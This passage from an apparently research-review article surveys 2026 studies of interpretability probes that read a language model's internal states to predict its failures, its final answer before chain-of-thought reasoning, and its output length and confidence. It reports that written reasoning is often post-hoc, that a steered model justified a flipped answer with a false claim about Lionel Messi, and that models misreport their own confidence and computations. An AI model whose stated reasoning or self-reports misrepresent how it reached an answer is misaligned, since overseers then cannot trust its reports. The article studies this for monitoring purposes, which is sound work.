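The weakness on mathematics comes partly from training the probe on trivia. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics questions instead and reached an AUROC of up to 0.85. But prediction got harder when the model reasoned for longer. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. One explanation is that a model that reasons for longer does more of the work after the probe measures it. But a more flexible probe still scored 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was there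 in a form the simpler probe missed.

### Reading the answer itself

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether probes could predict a model's final answer just before it began to reason. They gave five small models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped the models most.

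A probe could predict a model's answer early by reading a signal that usually matches the final answer but has no effect on it. To test this, Cox and colleagues pushed the model's internal state along the probe's direction while the model reasoned. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. One model pushed towards "yes" supported its new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The signal that the probe reads therefore does affect the answer. But because Cox and colleagues pushed at every token of the reasoning, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the state before reasoning began.

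They also replaced some of the models' reasoning with text containing a mistake. On questions about anachronisms, this reversed more than half of each model's answers, even though the probes for this task were nearly perfect. So the early answer was a strong inclination that later text could still overturn. The failure of the static-data condition over a whole answer therefore has practical effects, since the words a model rereads can change its output.

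*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and compared three ways to find the answer partway through the reasoning: using a probe, interrupting the model to make it answer at once, and having another model read the reasoning and say whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the interruption revealed the final answer long before the other model could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the interruption were much less accurate at first and improved gradually as the reasoning progressed. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

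Interrupting the model gives the best evidence here that it can use its early information, because the model itself turns that information into an answer. This doesn't prove the answer was already complete, since the model does some more computing while it responds to the interruption.

On some tasks, a probe finds no early sign of the model's answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Their probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier questions, the early states gave a rough indication of the answer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching rather than a precise plan.

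A probe may also detect a word only because the model is about to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which a model considers several candidates by name. They trained two probes on the model's state just before it first named a wrong candidate, one to predict the next name and the other to predict the final answer. With Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, compared with 18.6% for guessing the final answer. The final answer became readable only shortly before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Probe accuracy for the final answer rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens before that point to 85.7% one token before it.

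A high score at the last moment may therefore reflect only the odds for the next token, which a model has to compute anyway. But this doesn't explain every early reading. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, they could read the final answer much more easily than the next candidate the model would mention. That fits Boppana's results on the same kind of question. The two experiments by Han and colleagues used different models, tasks and probes, so it's unclear which difference reversed the result.

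### Computing an answer and stating it

Models often can't report what a probe finds in their internal state. Dong and colleagues could predict the length of a reply fairly well from the state at the end of the prompt. When they asked models to estimate the length, estimates from models without instruction training had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and most instruction-trained models did only slightly better. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, where the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.502, compared with 0.804 for the probe.

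The probe has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from many examples with known results, while the model has to answer without that training. Even so, on simple arithmetic, the stated confidence of the larger Llama 3.3 70B scored higher than the probe, 0.913 against 0.835.

Models can also have trouble reporting the probabilities they compute for text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than other models' replies did.

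The gap can also affect the answer itself. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes an experiment on arithmetic problems with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers copied the internal state at one token of a model's written reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same problem without showing any steps. The second run often gave the correct answer even when the original reasoning ended in a wrong one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites similar evidence from probes, which may find the correct answer in a model's internal state while the model is writing a wrong one.

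The second run does some further computing, so the copied state may not have contained a finished answer. But it contained enough for the model to reach one, and the model still printed something else. If a probe finds "42", the correct answer to a problem, in the internal state of a model that then prints "40", the probe has identified the correct answer but failed to predict the output.
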